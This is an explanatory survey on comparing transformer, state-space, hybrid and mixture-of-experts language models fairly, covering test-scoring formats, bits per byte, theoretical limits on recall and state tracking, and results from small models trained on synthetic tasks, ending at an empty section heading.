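# Comparing language models across architectures fairly: transformers, state-space models and mixture-of-experts in behavioural testing

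## What is being compared, and what would make a comparison fair

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its architecture is the arrangement of computations that turns the text into those probabilities. Since the late 2010s, nearly all large language models have shared one architecture, the transformer, and researchers developed their benchmarks for comparing models around it. Other designs now compete with it. State-space models such as Mamba carry earlier text forward in a memory of fixed size. Hybrid models combine state-space layers with transformer layers, and mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token.

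When two models with different architectures take the same test and one scores higher, the gap may reflect an ability that only one of them has. It may also come from unequal training, or from a test format that suits one architecture better than the other. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing roughly how each kind of model works and how a test turns a model's output into a score.

### How each kind of model processes a token

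Every model discussed here first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Some layers move information between tokens, while others transform each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary.

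In a transformer, attention moves the information between tokens. For each token $t$ an attention layer computes three vectors: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It compares the query with the key of every token up to and including $t$, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}\alpha_{ts}\,v_s,\qquad \alpha_{ts}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d)}$$

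Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weight $\alpha_{ts}$ is large where query and key match well, so a single earlier token can dominate the average even from thousands of tokens back. To allow this, the model must store the keys and values of the whole text. A feed-forward layer follows each attention layer and processes every token separately, with two matrix multiplications and a nonlinear function between them. A dense transformer applies all its parameters to every token.

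A recurrent model has no such store. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, give the rule for a state-space layer, which keeps a state $h$ and updates it once per token:

$$h_t=A_t\,h_{t-1}+B_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\,h_t$$

The new state is the old state multiplied by a decay factor, plus the new input, and the output $y_t$ is computed from the state. A token's contribution to the state is therefore multiplied by the decay factor at every later step. With a constant factor of 0.9, about 35 per cent of the contribution remains after ten tokens and less than 0.01 per cent after a hundred. Older state-space models used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ at every position. Mamba computes them from the current token, so the layer can preserve an old item almost unchanged by keeping the decay factor near 1 and the new input near 0. Gu and Dao distinguish attention from recurrent models by how much they compress the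 context. Attention keeps all of it and needs more compute and memory as it grows, while a recurrent model needs less of both but can perform only as well as its state summarises the context.

Hybrid models use both attention and recurrent layers. *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the two as complementary, with attention retrieving exact earlier tokens and recurrence tracking things that change. They also differ in how much memory they use. The dimensions in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) imply that each attention layer in that open hybrid model stores 512 numbers for every token of text, while each recurrent (Mamba-2) layer holds a state of 524,288 numbers however long the text is. The attention layer's store matches the state in size at 1,024 tokens and is nearly a thousand times larger at a million tokens, the longest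 input the model supports.

A mixture-of-experts model changes the feed-forward layer. Where a dense model has one such network, an MoE layer has many in parallel, the experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$p(x)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx),\qquad y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k}c_i\,E_i(x)$$

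$W$ is the router's learned matrix, $E_i$ is the $i$-th expert, and the weight $c_i$ is often the router's probability $p_i$. Nemotron 3 Nano uses a sigmoid instead of the softmax. Its router picks 6 of 128 experts for each token, and two shared experts also run on every token. The model has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them on each token, not counting the embeddings that convert tokens into vectors.

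### Two choices, not one

The terms "transformer", "state-space model" and "mixture of experts" (MoE) cover two separate design choices rather than three competing architectures. One choice is whether to move information between tokens by attention or recurrence. The other is whether the part that works on each token alone is dense or MoE. A designer can combine these freely. For example, Nemotron 3 Nano is an MoE model that uses both attention and recurrence. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) lists 23 Mamba-2 layers, 23 MoE layers and 6 attention layers among the model's 52. In *BlackMamba*, Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2024) replaced both halves of the transformer, leaving a model with experts and no attention.

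In *MoE-Mamba*, Pióro, Ciebiera and colleagues (2024) trained small models of all four combinations on about 10 billion tokens of the same web text, with the same tokenizer. The table gives each model's active and total parameters and its final log perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

| Information between tokens | Without experts | With experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 25M active, 25M total: 3.43 | 25M active, 545M total: 3.23 |
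| Mamba | 27M active, 27M total: 3.34 | 26M active, 542M total: 3.19 |

Adding experts lowered the error by 0.20 in the transformer and by 0.15 in Mamba. Replacing attention with Mamba lowered it by 0.09 without experts and by 0.04 with them. Someone comparing only the dense transformer with MoE-Mamba would see a gap of 0.24 and might well credit it to the state-space layers, although most of it came with the experts. These models are tiny, so the effect sizes may not carry over to large ones. The grid also doesn't quite separate the two changes, since the plain Mamba has no separate feed-forward layer for the experts to replace. Any comparison of Nemotron 3 Nano with a dense transformer risks the same confusion, because the models differ in both respects.

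### How a test produces a score

Most behavioural tests of language models rest on one quantity, the probability of a given answer after a given prompt. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used library for running benchmarks, set out the calculation. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens, the evaluator adds the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the answer so far:

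$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

On a multiple-choice question, the model's "choice" is the option with the highest value. The format determines what counts as an option. In cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator scores the full text of each answer, such as "oxygen" or "carbon dioxide". In letter format, the prompt lists the answers under A, B, C and D, and the evaluator scores only the letters.

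Cloze format needs a rule for answer length, because longer answers add up more negative log probabilities. Suppose "oxygen" has a log probability of −3.0 and "carbon dioxide" −3.5. Oxygen has the higher raw score, but dividing by length in bytes (6 and 14) gives −0.50 and −0.25, so carbon dioxide becomes the model's answer. Letter format avoids this problem but requires a small amount of in-context recall, because the model has to keep the list of options available and connect the right one with its letter. Running the MMLU exam on the same models in both formats is one way to test whether this requirement lowers recurrent models' scores.

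The choice of format can outweigh differences between models, even within one architecture. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B, two dense transformers of about the same size, on the ARC-Challenge science questions in cloze and letter formats. Mistral beat Falcon by about 10 points in cloze format (50.1 against 40.2 per cent) and by more than 46 in letter format (72.4 against 25.9). Falcon's letter-format score is about what guessing among four options would give, but its cloze score shows it had some of the relevant knowledge.

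In other tests, the model writes freely and the evaluator extracts an answer from the text. The result also depends on the sampling settings and the extraction rule, which may miss a correct answer in an unexpected form. Commercial services often withhold token probabilities, so outsiders can test many models only this way. With any of these methods, an evaluator can put a few solved examples before the question to show the model what kind of answer is expected. These few-shot examples also lengthen the prompt, which increases a transformer's computation and takes up room in a recurrent model's fixed-size state.

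Researchers also measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. The traditional figure, perplexity, is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it misleads when two models split text into different tokens. Bits per byte removes the dependence. For a text of $N$ tokens and $B$ bytes,

$$\mathrm{BPB}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})=\frac{N}{B}\log_2(\mathrm{PPL})$$

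where PPL is the perplexity. Take a text of 1,000 bytes. One model splits it into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 in natural-log units, another into 200 tokens with an average loss of 2.4. The perplexities are 7.4 and 11.0, which favours the first model. In bits per byte the figures are 0.72 and 0.69, and the second model is the better predictor. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) reports bits per byte for English prose, books, code and eight languages, and scores its multiple-choice answers from byte-level probabilities too.

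Bits per byte corrects only for differences between tokenizers. Evaluators usually cut long documents into separate windows, and the first tokens of each window are hard to predict because little text precedes them. Biderman and colleagues note that this favours models with long windows. A recurrent model could carry its state from one window to the next, so resetting it at each boundary discards information that the design exists to keep. Two reasonable summaries of the same predictions can also rank architectures in opposite orders. Pióro and colleagues found that one small MoE-Mamba had lower perplexity throughout training than their mixture-of-experts transformer, but the transformer more often ranked the correct next token first. They conjecture that this is because attention can copy tokens verbatim.

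### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, the behaviour shown on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives two examples. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects that rest on a surface. They have the expectation but lack the motor control to act on it. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this might be because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee, Nim, sign language. He still failed to acquire its syntax, which strengthened the case for a real difference in linguistic competence between chimpanzees and humans.

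In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction between performance and competence for language models without appealing to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. An auxiliary factor is anything that lowers performance but is not part of the competence. Millière and Rathkopf use "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing capacity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, tokenization, context length and output limits among the auxiliary factors, and adds that one success does not prove a capacity either.

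Mismeasurement between architectures can be defined in these terms. Let $c$ be the score a model would reach if the test made no demands beyond the construct, which is the ability that the test is meant to measure. Let $d$ be the marks it loses to other demands. The observed score is $s=c-d$, and for two models

$$s_1-s_2=(c_1-c_2)-(d_1-d_2)$$

The last bracket is the mismeasurement. A clumsy format that lowers each model's score by five points doesn't change the gap between them. If it lowers one model's score by fifteen points and the other's by five, it creates a ten-point difference unrelated to the construct. The term $d$ can also be negative, as when a model was trained on the test questions and gains points without having the ability.

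Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, provide the best evidence that task demands affect models unequally. They gave 13 models, of 1 to 70 billion parameters, the same problems in a more and a less demanding form. One contrast compared producing an answer with assigning the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones. The other compared answering a direct question about which of two sentences was more grammatical, or which word came next, with having the probabilities read off directly. Scores were generally lower on the demanding form, and the drop was larger for smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, and the Pythia family of models often did not show the pattern. Abilities also appeared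 earlier in a single model's training when they were tested in the less demanding form.

All 13 models that Hu and Frank tested were dense transformers, so applying their finding to differences in architecture is an extension. It is plausible, because if a task demand reduces performance more in weaker models, it may also do so in models whose design makes that demand hard to meet. Hu and Frank do not estimate how large that effect would be.

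One proposed remedy is to trust probabilities over answers. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that a model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to strings, and its performance in what it does when prompted. This only partly helps comparisons across architectures. Measuring probabilities removes the need for a model to interpret an instruction and answer in a set form, but a recurrent model must still hold a long prompt in its state, and any information it loses will affect the probabilities.

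### Three requirements, and an objection

A comparison supports a conclusion about architecture if the models had comparable resources and took the test under comparable conditions, and if the test measured the same construct in each. If resources were unequal, the score gap may reflect a real difference in ability that architecture did not cause. If the conditions or the construct differed between models, the gap is not a valid measure of a difference in ability.

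Resources include parameters, training text, computation and memory, and matching models on one tends to make them differ on another. The two transformers in the table above have equal active parameters, but the one with experts has nearly 22 times as many in total, so which budget to hold equal is itself disputed. Treating models equally can also require different settings. Pióro and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each of their smaller designs, since a rate that suits one design may severely impair another.

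The same caution applies to test conditions, because identical prompts may be unequal tests. Firestone points out that psychologists who study reward give water to rodents, stickers to children and money to adults, because a dollar bill would not be a reward to a rat. Sometimes the conditions differ by oversight. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested clauses, but the people had received instruction, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Batching can add a hidden condition to tests of an MoE model. Pióro and colleagues cap the number of tokens that each expert accepts from a batch, and the layer skips the excess. If an evaluator kept that cap during a test, a model's answer to one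 question could depend on which other questions were in the batch.

Millière and Rathkopf offer a usable criterion for whether a demand is auxiliary. The demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the construct, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Suppose a recurrent model knows some chemistry but loses track of which option stood beside which letter. The marks it loses are mismeasurement if the test is a chemistry exam, but a test of in-context recall is meant to detect that failure. Two models can also be tested on the same construct when they use different methods. A model that reaches right answers by a general procedure has the ability, even if a transformer would use a different procedure.

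One can object that correcting for poor recall gives the weaker model too much credit. A lawyer who wants a clause quoted from page 40 of a contract needs a model that can recall it, so a score that estimates how the model would do with a better memory would mislead them. Hu and Frank leave room for this view, since they hold that evaluators should weigh a test's demands against their own goals, which may include exposing weaknesses as well as revealing knowledge.

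The objection is sound for choosing a product, but it does not justify a single mixed score. The lawyer cannot tell from a low mark on a letter-format chemistry exam whether the model lacked chemistry or recall, and she cares about only one of them. A separate measurement would serve her better. Ai2 provides one by scoring predictions on repeated text apart from the rest. Among three models of one billion parameters, the purely recurrent one did worse than both the transformer and the hybrid on repeated tokens, but better than the transformer on non-repeated, meaning-bearing words.

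## What theory says each architecture can and cannot compute

Some of the difference between architectures on recall follows from arithmetic alone. A model with a fixed-size memory has a limited number of memory states. Once there are more possible texts than states, at least two texts leave the model in the same state, and it can no longer tell them apart. Such results hold whatever data a model was trained on, so they are good evidence that some score gaps reflect ability. But most of them concern inputs that grow without limit, and a benchmark question may be far too short for them to apply.

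### Copying and recall with a fixed memory

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this observation into a bound on copying. A model reads a string of $L$ tokens, drawn at random from an alphabet of $D$, and then has to write the string out again. The model updates a state once per token and chooses each output from the state alone. Let $|S|$ be the number of states it can be in. After the last input token, the state fixes everything the model goes on to write, so the model can produce at most $|S|$ different outputs. Each output is a correct copy of only one string, and there are $D^L$ equally likely strings. Therefore

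$$P(\text{error})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so a state of 1,000 bits could in principle hold 212 of them. The limit is sharp, since at 220 letters the same model can copy fewer than one string in ten billion. The number of parameters doesn't affect the bound, because parameters are the same for every input and cannot store what a particular input contained.

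Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. At each step it takes the last $n$ tokens, finds where the same $n$ tokens occurred in the input, and writes the token that followed them there. This fails only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice, which has a probability below $L^2D^{-n}$ in a random text of $L$ tokens drawn from an alphabet of $D$. For 1,000 random letters, this bound is about 8 per cent with $n=5$ and 0.0005 per cent with $n=8$. The network's width therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. The transformer has an advantage because its store of keys and values grows with the text, and by the counting argument no model could copy with much less memory.

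Tests seldom require a model to reproduce a whole text, but a model that reads the text before the question has to store every item the question could be about. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) shows that, for exact recall, the size of any recurrent model's state must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

### Why the order of a prompt matters

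The memory needed for recall also depends on the order of the input. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) shows that recall is essentially equivalent to set disjointness, a standard problem in communication complexity. An algorithm reads a set $A$ and then a set $B$, and must decide whether they share a member. In one of the paper's examples, $A$ is {7, 11, 17, 16, 4, 6, 9} and $B$ is {8, 1, 5, 6}. Only 6 is in both sets, but an algorithm that reads $A$ first has to store all seven of its numbers, because any of them could appear in $B$. If $B$ comes first, the algorithm stores only four numbers and checks each member of $A$ against them as it reads.

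The saving can be large. Suppose the members come from a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens. Any two different first sets must leave the algorithm in different states, because some second set overlaps with one of them and not the other. The algorithm therefore needs at least as many states as there are possible first sets. That takes about 2,040 bits if the first set has 1,000 members and about 88 bits if it has ten.

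In a recall task, the items in the text correspond to $A$ and the questions to $B$. A model that reads "When did Galileo move to Florence?" before a long biography needs to keep only one fact from it. If the question comes after the biography, the model has to keep every fact that a question might concern. Reading-comprehension tests usually put the document before the question, so a recurrent model needs more memory for them than it would in the reverse order. Attention keeps the whole text in either order, so this bound does not affect it.

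Reading the prompt twice removes the penalty for a bad order. Arora and colleagues prove that a recurrent model that reads the prompt $p$ times needs a state of order $\min(|A|,|B|)/p$ bits, whereas a single pass can require $\max(|A|,|B|)$. They also construct a recurrent model that comes close to the lower figure with two readings. These results give a theoretical reason to repeat the prompt, which raises the scores of many released recurrent models.

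### How much one layer could hold

These bounds matter only when the text outgrows the state, and current models have large states. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, describe a model of seven billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI in which three of every four attention layers have given way to Gated DeltaNet layers. Each such layer has 30 heads, which work in parallel, and each head keeps a matrix of 96 by 192 numbers:

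$$30\times 96\times 192 = 552{,}960\ \text{numbers}$$

At 16 bits per number, this is 8.85 million bits, or 1.05 MiB. For each token, a full attention layer with 32 heads stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value per head. For 32,768 tokens, that makes $2\times32\times128\times32{,}768$, or about 268 million numbers. They occupy 512 MiB, which is 485 times as much.

Even at the smaller figure, the state of one Gated DeltaNet layer has enough raw bits for roughly 266,000 random ten-digit phone numbers, at $\log_2 10^{10}\approx 33.2$ bits each. If every number comes with a random five-letter name, there is room for about 156,000 entries. Neither list would fit into a prompt of 32,768 tokens. Yet Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters fall behind a much smaller transformer on phone books of about 70 entries. Such a phone book needs only about 4,000 bits, or 250 values of 16 bits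 each, so the counting bound alone cannot explain these failures.

Raw bits do overstate what a layer can use. In the simplest version, a recurrent layer stores an association by adding the product of a value vector and a key vector to its matrix, and looks it up by multiplying the matrix by the key. If the keys have length 1, looking up item $j$ gives

$$S=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top},\qquad S\,k_j = v_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i^{\top}k_j)\,v_i$$

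The last sum is interference from the other items. It is zero if all the keys are at right angles to each other, but a 96-dimensional space has room for only 96 such keys. With more than 96, every lookup returns the right value plus some noise, and the model has to estimate which token is correct.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much survives this interference. They trained small recurrent layers on lists of random key–value pairs. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the number of pairs a simple linear-attention layer could recall grew roughly in proportion to the size of its state, at one pair for every 36 numbers in the state. At 16 bits each, 36 numbers hold 576 bits, while a key and a value from that vocabulary need at most 30, so the usable capacity is about a twentieth of the raw capacity. If the ratio carried over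 to Olmo Hybrid, one of its recurrent layers could hold about 15,000 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto also trained a larger layer, from DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, only on recall. It retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of about 16,000 tokens.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce this skill. In the same study, a transformer trained on web text learned to copy from its context, but a comparable recurrent model did not. After fine-tuning on copying, the recurrent model could reproduce long passages accurately. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that web text gives too little incentive to learn copying, since rare word pairs that recur within a document account for only 1.7 per cent of its tokens. That explanation fits failures on short lists much better than a memory shortage does, but it doesn't explain why the transformer learned to copy from the same text.

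### Keeping track of changes

State tracking requires a model to apply a series of updates in order and report the result. For example, a prompt might list swaps among five balls (1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, and so on) and ask where ball 5 is at the end. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this example and proves that Mamba and its predecessor S4 cannot do the task for arbitrarily long sequences if a widely held conjecture is true. Transformers have the same limitation, although a recurrent model seems better suited to the task because it has a running state that it could update at each swap.

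The proof classifies problems by how far a computer can split them into parallel steps. The class TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve with gates that can count and a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. In the class NC¹, the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Tracking the order of five objects through a sequence of arbitrary rearrangements is among the hardest problems in NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as is conjectured, no model confined to TC⁰ can solve that problem at every input length.

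Unrolling the update rule of a state-space layer shows why Mamba is confined to TC⁰:

$$h_t=\sum_{j\le t}\left(A_tA_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\right)B_j\,x_j$$

Mamba's matrices $A$ are diagonal, so each entry of the state has its own multiplier and the entries never mix. The long product of these matrices then reduces to separate products of numbers, which a shallow circuit can compute. The order of multiplication also doesn't affect the result, unlike the order of a series of swaps.

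The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers and numerical precision that grows only logarithmically with input length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) reaches the same conclusion even when precision grows polynomially. Both results apply to models that must answer in a single pass. A model that can write down the balls' positions as it goes makes many passes, so the limit does not carry over to tests that allow intermediate steps.

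Two tests of the same construct can also differ in computational hardness because they present the task differently. Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game is NC¹-hard when each move gives only the starting and target squares. Standard chess notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier. They make a similar point about tests that ask a model to track objects in a story, where one published format is not NC¹-hard but a rewritten version is.

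Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, trace part of the recurrent models' difficulty to a small design choice. They begin with parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A single number can keep the answer:

$$h_t=\begin{cases}1-h_{t-1} & \text{if } x_t=1\\ h_{t-1} & \text{if } x_t=0\end{cases}$$

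The state $h$ starts at 0, flips between 0 and 1 at each 1 in the input, and otherwise stays the same. Each flip multiplies the old state by −1 and adds 1. Mamba cannot do this because its multiplier lies between 0 and 1. On a long run of ones, its state drifts in one direction until, at finite precision, it effectively stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating.

Grazzi and colleagues prove more generally that a linear recurrent model can solve parity at all lengths only if at least one layer's update matrix can have a negative or complex eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it otherwise leaves unchanged. Extending the range of Mamba's eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] adds no computation, and in the best of three training runs it raised Mamba's parity score from chance to perfect.

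Following swaps requires more than parity does, because the update has to move information between entries of the state. DeltaNet's update matrix, $I-\beta kk^{\top}$, can do this. With $k=(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\beta=1$, the original matrix and the one with an extended range are

$$I-kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-2kk^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

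If the state holds 5 and 9, the first matrix turns them into 7 and 7, so their original order is lost. The second swaps them. A single layer that can make such swaps can track any sequence of them. Rearranging $k$ objects in one step takes a product of up to $k-1$ such matrices. With products like these and enough layers, a linear recurrent model can simulate any finite-state machine. However, the number of layers in the proof may grow exponentially with the number of states, so the proof shows that the simulation is possible but doesn't provide a practical design.

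Knowing that a model is recurrent is therefore not enough to predict whether it can track state. Mamba with negative multipliers can solve parity, but its matrices are still diagonal, so the limit on tracking swaps of five balls still applies. Layers with the same name can also differ. Olmo Hybrid uses Gated DeltaNet with the extra factor of 2, while the Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 hybrids omit it, according to the paper *Olmo Hybrid*.

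### What a hybrid adds

Attention and recurrence have complementary limits, and *Olmo Hybrid* combines these limits in a task called state-based recall. A short program defines a long list of zeros and ones, and five variables that each hold a position in the list. It then repeatedly swaps the variables' values, and the task is to give the entry at the position the first variable ends up holding. A transformer can look up the entry but, on the conjecture above, cannot follow the swaps. A recurrent model with a suitable update can follow the swaps, but a long enough list will not fit into its state. A hybrid can do both with a single change of layer type. It can follow the swaps in recurrent layers and then look up the entry with attention, or look up all five entries first and then swap those.

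The table gives the position for inputs of unlimited length. An asterisk marks results that depend on the conjecture.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba | Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | Hybrid of attention and that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from a random list | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Five objects under repeated swaps | No* | No* | Yes | Yes |
| State-based recall | No* | No | No | Yes |

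Merrill and colleagues built the task in the last row to need both abilities, so the result is less surprising than it may appear. Real code contains steps that need both, but the theorem does not show how often. A second theorem in the same paper, which is harder to foresee, shows that hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹ if the prompt ends with enough blank tokens, which give the model extra positions to compute in. One of these problems is finding the truth value of a nested formula of "and" and "or", which has no obvious division into tracking and lookup. Both theorems assume an idealised attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest.

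### What experts add

The copying bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so adding experts to a recurrent model does not change it. Experts do affect what a model can store in its parameters during training. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) argues that experts improve memorisation more than reasoning, and proves two results for one-layer transformers whose router picks one expert at a time.

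One result concerns memorising $n$ random inputs, each with an arbitrary yes-or-no label. There are $2^n$ ways to label them. A network with $W$ parameters of $c$ bits each can represent at most $2^{cW}$ different functions, so it needs at least $n/c$ parameters. A dense transformer uses all of these on every input. In an MoE, the router can divide the inputs among $K$ experts, and each expert has to memorise only about $n/K$ of them. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the active parameters come to

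$$\frac{n}{K}+Km$$

where $m$ is the width of the network, the length of its token vectors. With $K=\sqrt{n/m}$, this is of order $\sqrt{nm}$. For a billion inputs and a width of 1,000, the formula suggests 1,000 experts and active parameters in the low millions, against about a billion for the dense model. The total number of parameters is about the same in both.

The other result concerns a graph, a set of points with connections between some of them. The model is given the list of connections and must decide whether a path of exactly two steps joins two given points. Such a path exists when the points have a neighbour in common, so this is set disjointness again. In a one-layer transformer, attention has to gather the relevant connections into one vector before any expert can work on them. If the vector is too narrow to carry the information, adding experts cannot recover it. With a fixed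 number of attention heads, the width must be at least of order $|V|/\log N$, where $|V|$ is the number of points and $N$ is the length of the input. A dense transformer of width $|V|$ can solve the problem.

Jelassi and colleagues compare dense and MoE models with equal total parameters. A dense model's parameter count grows with the square of its width, and that of an MoE with $K$ experts grows with $K$ times the square, so the MoE must be narrower by a factor of $\sqrt K$. For example, an MoE with 64 experts has a width of 512 if it has as many parameters as a dense model of width 4,096. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $(\log N)^2$, the MoE is too narrow for a problem that the dense model can solve.

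This conclusion depends on which parameters one holds equal. At the same width and the same active parameters, the MoE can do anything the dense model can, since all its experts could be copies of the dense network. The theorem therefore shows that extra experts cannot replace width, not that they do any harm. It also covers only one graph problem, standing in for reasoning, in a one-layer network, and a deeper network could gather the connections in stages. The broader claim about reasoning therefore rests on the models that Jelassi and colleagues trained, and comparing those models raises the question of which budget to hold equal.

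### From theorems to test scores

Theory shows that a purely recurrent model will fail to copy random text that is long enough, regardless of prompt or training. For a single layer of the size used in Olmo Hybrid, however, that length is more than half a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A model could in principle hold more ordinary prose, which is more predictable and so can be compressed. If a recurrent model fails at a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, the cause is more likely to be interference, training or the format of the test than limited capacity.

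The theorems also let a benchmark designer choose the winner in advance. A benchmark of long lists followed by questions favours attention, and one that requires tracking swaps favours Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues. For lookup tasks, the order of the prompt can change which architecture does better. In *Repeat After Me*, models trained on short strings had to find a given sequence in a longer one and report what came next to it. Transformers did much better than Mamba when the sequence to find came after the text, but when it came before, Mamba scored perfectly at the longer lengths and beat some of the transformers. Averaging over many tasks does not avoid the problem, because the average depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains.

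A proof that an architecture can solve a task shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. Lindqvist and Orvieto's recurrent model, for example, had room for thousands of associations but had not learned to copy. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues trained models on the hardest rearrangement problem and on a milder one within TC⁰, for which the known limit does not rule out a solution. On the milder problem, transformers, S4 and Mamba still needed more layers as the sequences grew longer. Merrill and colleagues could not determine whether these architectures have no fixed-depth solution to it or whether training had failed to find one.

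## Small models trained on artificial tasks

To find out what an architecture learns in practice, researchers train small models from scratch on a generated task that isolates one skill. A program writes the examples with random content, so no model can have trained on the answers before. The researchers set the length and difficulty of the examples. The models may have only one or two layers, which makes it practical to repeat the training with many settings.

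This design removes many of a benchmark's extra demands. The model learns the answer format during training, so it doesn't have to interpret an instruction or match answers to letters. But a gap between two architectures can still come from the experiment. In several well-known cases, it came from how the models were trained or from a small component that only one of them had.

### Recall, and its share of the language-modelling gap

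Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, introduced a task called multi-query associative recall. The model reads a list of keys and values and then a series of keys, and has to give the value that belongs to each. Their example uses letters as keys and digits as values:

| | Pairs | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 | A C F E B |
| Correct output | | 4 6 1 2 3 |

The pairs change with every sequence, so the model cannot memorise them. A two-layer transformer can solve the task by lookup. The first layer adds information about the previous token to each position, so the position of the 4 also carries the information "comes after A". In the second layer, attention matches the query A to that information and copies the 4. Researchers call an attention head that does this second step an induction head. A recurrent model instead has to keep all five pairs in its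 state.

Earlier versions of the recall task had a single query at a fixed position and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Gated convolutions, a family of attention-free models that includes Hyena, H3 and RWKV, solved them perfectly for most sequence lengths but predicted real text less well than transformers did. Arora and colleagues traced this discrepancy to the artificial task, which was easier than the recall that real text requires. With several queries and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer gated convolutions exceeded 90 per cent accuracy only if their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens. Attention models solved the task at every length up to 512 tokens with vectors of 64 numbers.

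To measure how much recall matters in real text, they trained 17 models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large text collection. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same document, such as the second "Rice" in a text about Tim Rice. They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training data, because a model could have memorised them. Recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between the gated convolutions and attention. At about 360 million parameters, the transformer had a perplexity of 1.98 on recall tokens and Hyena had 3.83, while their perplexities on all other tokens were nearly the same, at 10.62 and 10.75. Even a transformer of 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

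Recall tokens explained nearly all of the gap for Hyena and RWKV, but only about 40 per cent for a model built from long convolutions without gates, which was worse at everything. Arora and colleagues found stronger evidence than these averages by intervening on a model. They added three attention layers to a simple gated convolution and let them act only on tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, close to the transformer's 9.44. When the same layers acted on randomly chosen tokens, perplexity rose to 12.94.

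These figures are from 2023 and do not cover Mamba. A gated convolution weights earlier tokens by their distance, and the weights stay the same regardless of the text. It therefore cannot look back ten tokens for one name and nine for the next. Mamba's update depends on the current token, so it does not have this limitation.

### A ranking that depends on the task

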